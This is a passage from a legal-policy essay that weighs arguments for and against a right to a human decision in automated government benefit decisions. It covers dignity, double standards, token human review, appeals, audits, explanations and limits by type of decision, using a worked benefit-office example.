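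The third argument appeals to dignity. Its Kantian version holds that the state must not treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity in 2006 when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane. Huq distrusts the word, citing a survey that found five meanings of "dignity" in the US Supreme Court's opinions alone. He also argues that human decisions can humiliate people, for example when a powerful stranger quickly goes through an applicant's failings and perhaps dislikes her. Some people might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them that way.

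The manual makes the dignity argument even less certain. An official who listens to an account of a mother's illness and then applies the four-night rule has reduced the applicant to a number, as the classifier did with its score of 0.50. Courtesy still has value, and a person can offer it sincerely. But an office can have a courteous person explain a decision and help with an appeal without having her make the decision.

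Huq suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an "aesthetic preference" that will puzzle our children. That prediction is a guess, and it doesn't address the objection of someone who feels degraded by a machine's decision now. But other people would rather avoid a caseworker, so the feeling of degradation is a better argument for letting people choose between a human and a machine than for requiring a human for everyone.

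The fourth argument is that people are owed a human reasoner. Huq quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's view that giving reasons shows respect and is a way of "opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". On this view, the applicant is owed a decision-maker who can understand her reasons and might be persuaded by them. The official with the manual fails this test because, although she understands the letter perfectly, nothing in it can affect what she does.

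A language model that has the letter and the freedom to act on it may come closer to responding to reasons, at least in its behaviour. If that ability is what matters, the right should protect people from inflexible officials as well as inflexible programs, and some machines might satisfy it. A defender of the right can add that only people belong to the community whose reasons law is supposed to express, but would then need to explain why an official's membership matters if the official can't respond to reasons.

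### The charge of a double standard

Several critics think lawmakers hold machines to a higher standard than people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that regulators may demand more insight into algorithms than anyone can get into people, perhaps because regulators overestimate how transparent people are. People normally justify their actions by citing their beliefs and aims, not their brain activity, and Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the same level of explanation from a machine.

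Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, extends the charge to the whole debate. She would compare people and machines on present performance, how many people each can serve, opacity, how easily others can trace their failures, prospects of improvement, and who is liable for harm. Where machines do better, she wants a right to demand automation and sometimes a duty to provide it. Aviation already has a rule of this kind. Aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

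The aviation rule works because everyone agrees on the aim, and a collision is easy to recognise. A benefit office has an equally clear aim when it checks an income. But it has no agreed measure of hardship, so no one can show that a machine decides hardship claims better until people agree on what a good decision is. Some of Lobel's examples also support a different conclusion. In one study she cites, software improved the work of child welfare caseworkers, who were still in the loop.

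Not every difference in treatment is a double standard. It is reasonable to test a model more strictly before use because its misreading can affect every applicant, while a caseworker's affects only her own files. It does not follow that a person should approve each decision, because a fault that runs through the whole system calls for someone to examine the system as a whole.

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument. He would ask in each case whether an automated system is better, then require the agency to test and audit it, with a possible exception for fundamental choices between values. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions, especially where they now wait years for a human one. He mentions eBay's automated tool for resolving disputes, whose users reportedly return to the site more often than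 customers who never had a dispute. That is encouraging but weak evidence about government decisions, because people applying for benefits can't go elsewhere as eBay's customers can.

Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law in Helsinki, criticises the kind of human legislators have in mind. In a lecture described in Universiteit Leiden's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026), she argued that European technology law has created "new humans", abstract figures who are neither ordinary natural persons nor civil servants and whose main qualification is that they are not machines. She calls the underlying attitude "naïve human exceptionalism". In an abstract from Universiteit Leiden (2026), she proposes treating digital tools, officials, their work and even their mindsets as "legal technologies".

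Koivisto and Sebastian Schwemer apply the criticism to particular EU laws in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The AI Act requires human oversight, the GDPR requires human intervention, and the Digital Services Act requires human review of complaints about removed online content, but it is often unclear what makes the human's involvement legitimate. They observe that people may trust human decisions because human flaws are at least familiar. But familiar flaws can still be hard to predict in a given case, as the disagreement between judges shows.

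The charge of naivety is only partly fair. The Digital Services Act requires "appropriately qualified staff", and the AI Act describes in some detail what an overseer must be able to understand and do, even if few people could do all of it. Treating officials as one technology among others makes them easier to compare with software on speed or error, but it leaves out their legal authority to decide.

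### A human who only seems to be there

An office can also satisfy people's wish for a human without giving them one. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser separate whether a person really influences individual decisions from whether one appears to. In the benefit office, the four combinations might look like this:

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a caseworker interviews the applicant and decides | "Skeuomorphic humanity": the letter bears a caseworker's name, but software decided |
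| **No person seems to be involved** | "Faux automation": a website gives the answer, but a hidden worker decided | "Full automation": a website gives the answer, and software decided |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older one without its function, such as the shutter sound on a phone's camera. The caseworker who approves a refusal after twenty seconds is close to being one. She could in theory overturn it, but Brennan-Marquez and colleagues require the human to have meaningful influence, and her signature mostly makes the letter look like a person's decision.

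They identify two kinds of harm when a decision appears to be made by a person but is automated. The applicant may feel deceived, and she loses a real chance to contest the decision, perhaps because she writes to the caseworker about a judgment the caseworker never made. The public also loses the chance to decide whether it accepts automation in that area, because it doesn't know the decisions are automated. This second harm can occur even if every decision is correct.

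Appearances have a legitimate role. Judges withdraw from cases in which they merely seem biased, because people need to be able to trust courts. But a token human signature hides a reason for doubt instead of removing it, as a judge's withdrawal would. And since survey participants rated a very brief human review as highly as a thorough one, an office would gain little public approval by doing more than the minimum.

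Telling people truthfully whether a person or software made a decision would address part of the problem without requiring a human to decide. Lobel opposes a general right to know that a decision came from AI, partly because she thinks the law should not encourage irrational fear of machines. But an applicant who is refused a benefit has a practical reason to know, because they should check the form if software decided from it, or what the caseworker understood if a caseworker decided after an interview.

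### Appeals, audits, explanations and limits by type

Jeremias Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the purposes of Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, whereas Huq prefers simply to improve the machine. In the benefit office, Adam-Prassl's approach could mean that officials and claimants help write the policy, a refused applicant can contest the result, and an elected body decides whether the office may use the system at all.

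In an appeal, unlike in routine approval, the human reviewer sees only cases in which someone objects, and the objection may contain new information. An audit looks for faults across the system, so it catches different errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office refuses 1,000 claims for payment, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the people it wrongly refused appeal, as do 45 whom it rightly refused. The caseworker who hears the appeals reverses 24 of the wrong refusals but also 9 of the right ones, and 76 people still lack money they are owed.

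Auditors then check 200 of the original refusals at random and find 20 errors, 14 of them because the model mishandled absences to care for a relative. If the office fixes the fault and reopens the old files, it can expect to correct about 70 of the 100 mistakes, including those affecting people who never complained. This supports Huq's view that systemic repair helps more people than individual review does. But most of the other 30 or so mistakes have unusual causes that the audit would not trace, and an appeal remains the best hope for the applicants they affect. Appeals also give the auditors evidence about where to look.

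An audit needs a standard to compare decisions against. For decisions about income, payslips are enough. For decisions about what counts as a "main home", experienced officials have to decide the sampled cases afresh, which brings back human judgment at a stage when they have time to exercise it. For discretionary payments, auditors can check only whether the system ignored something relevant or treated similar cases differently.

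An explanation does not correct a mistake by itself, but an applicant who learns that only her nights away counted knows to send the letter about her mother. Without an explanation, an appeal is largely guesswork. The duty to explain should not depend on who decided, so a human official who follows the four-night rule should have to disclose it too. If the law requires an explanation only for automated decisions, an office can escape the duty by adding a caseworker, and it has an incentive to add one who does very little.

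Limits by type of decision reserve certain matters for people, however good the machines are, as German and Finnish law do for some official decisions. They suit the arguments that pass the test of the manual, because those arguments apply to some decisions much more than others. Role reversal matters most in criminal punishment, and answerability matters most where an official chooses between lawful outcomes. Huq accepts local reasons for a human decision, which leaves room for such limits, so he and the defenders are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Their remaining disagreement is about how many types of decision to reserve for people.

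One of Huq's local reasons has grown stronger since he wrote. He thought machines might hinder the growth of the law because a model can refine its classifications without producing new public guidance. A language model can write such guidance in every ruling. If the office's model writes in one ruling that caring for a parent counts as a temporary absence, and later rulings follow it, that ruling has in effect become law. Someone with the authority to make law should have decided whether to adopt the rule.

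A limit can also cover only part of a type of decision, such as refusals. In the 1990s the European Commission was willing to let a bank's software approve a loan but wanted staff to study a refusal. The benefit office could likewise let a model grant hardship payments at once and send every proposed refusal to an official without a recommendation. Applicants with strong cases would not have to wait for a person. The office would make some mistaken grants, and Huq rightly warns that when the budget is fixed, such mistakes harm people in greater need who could have received the money.
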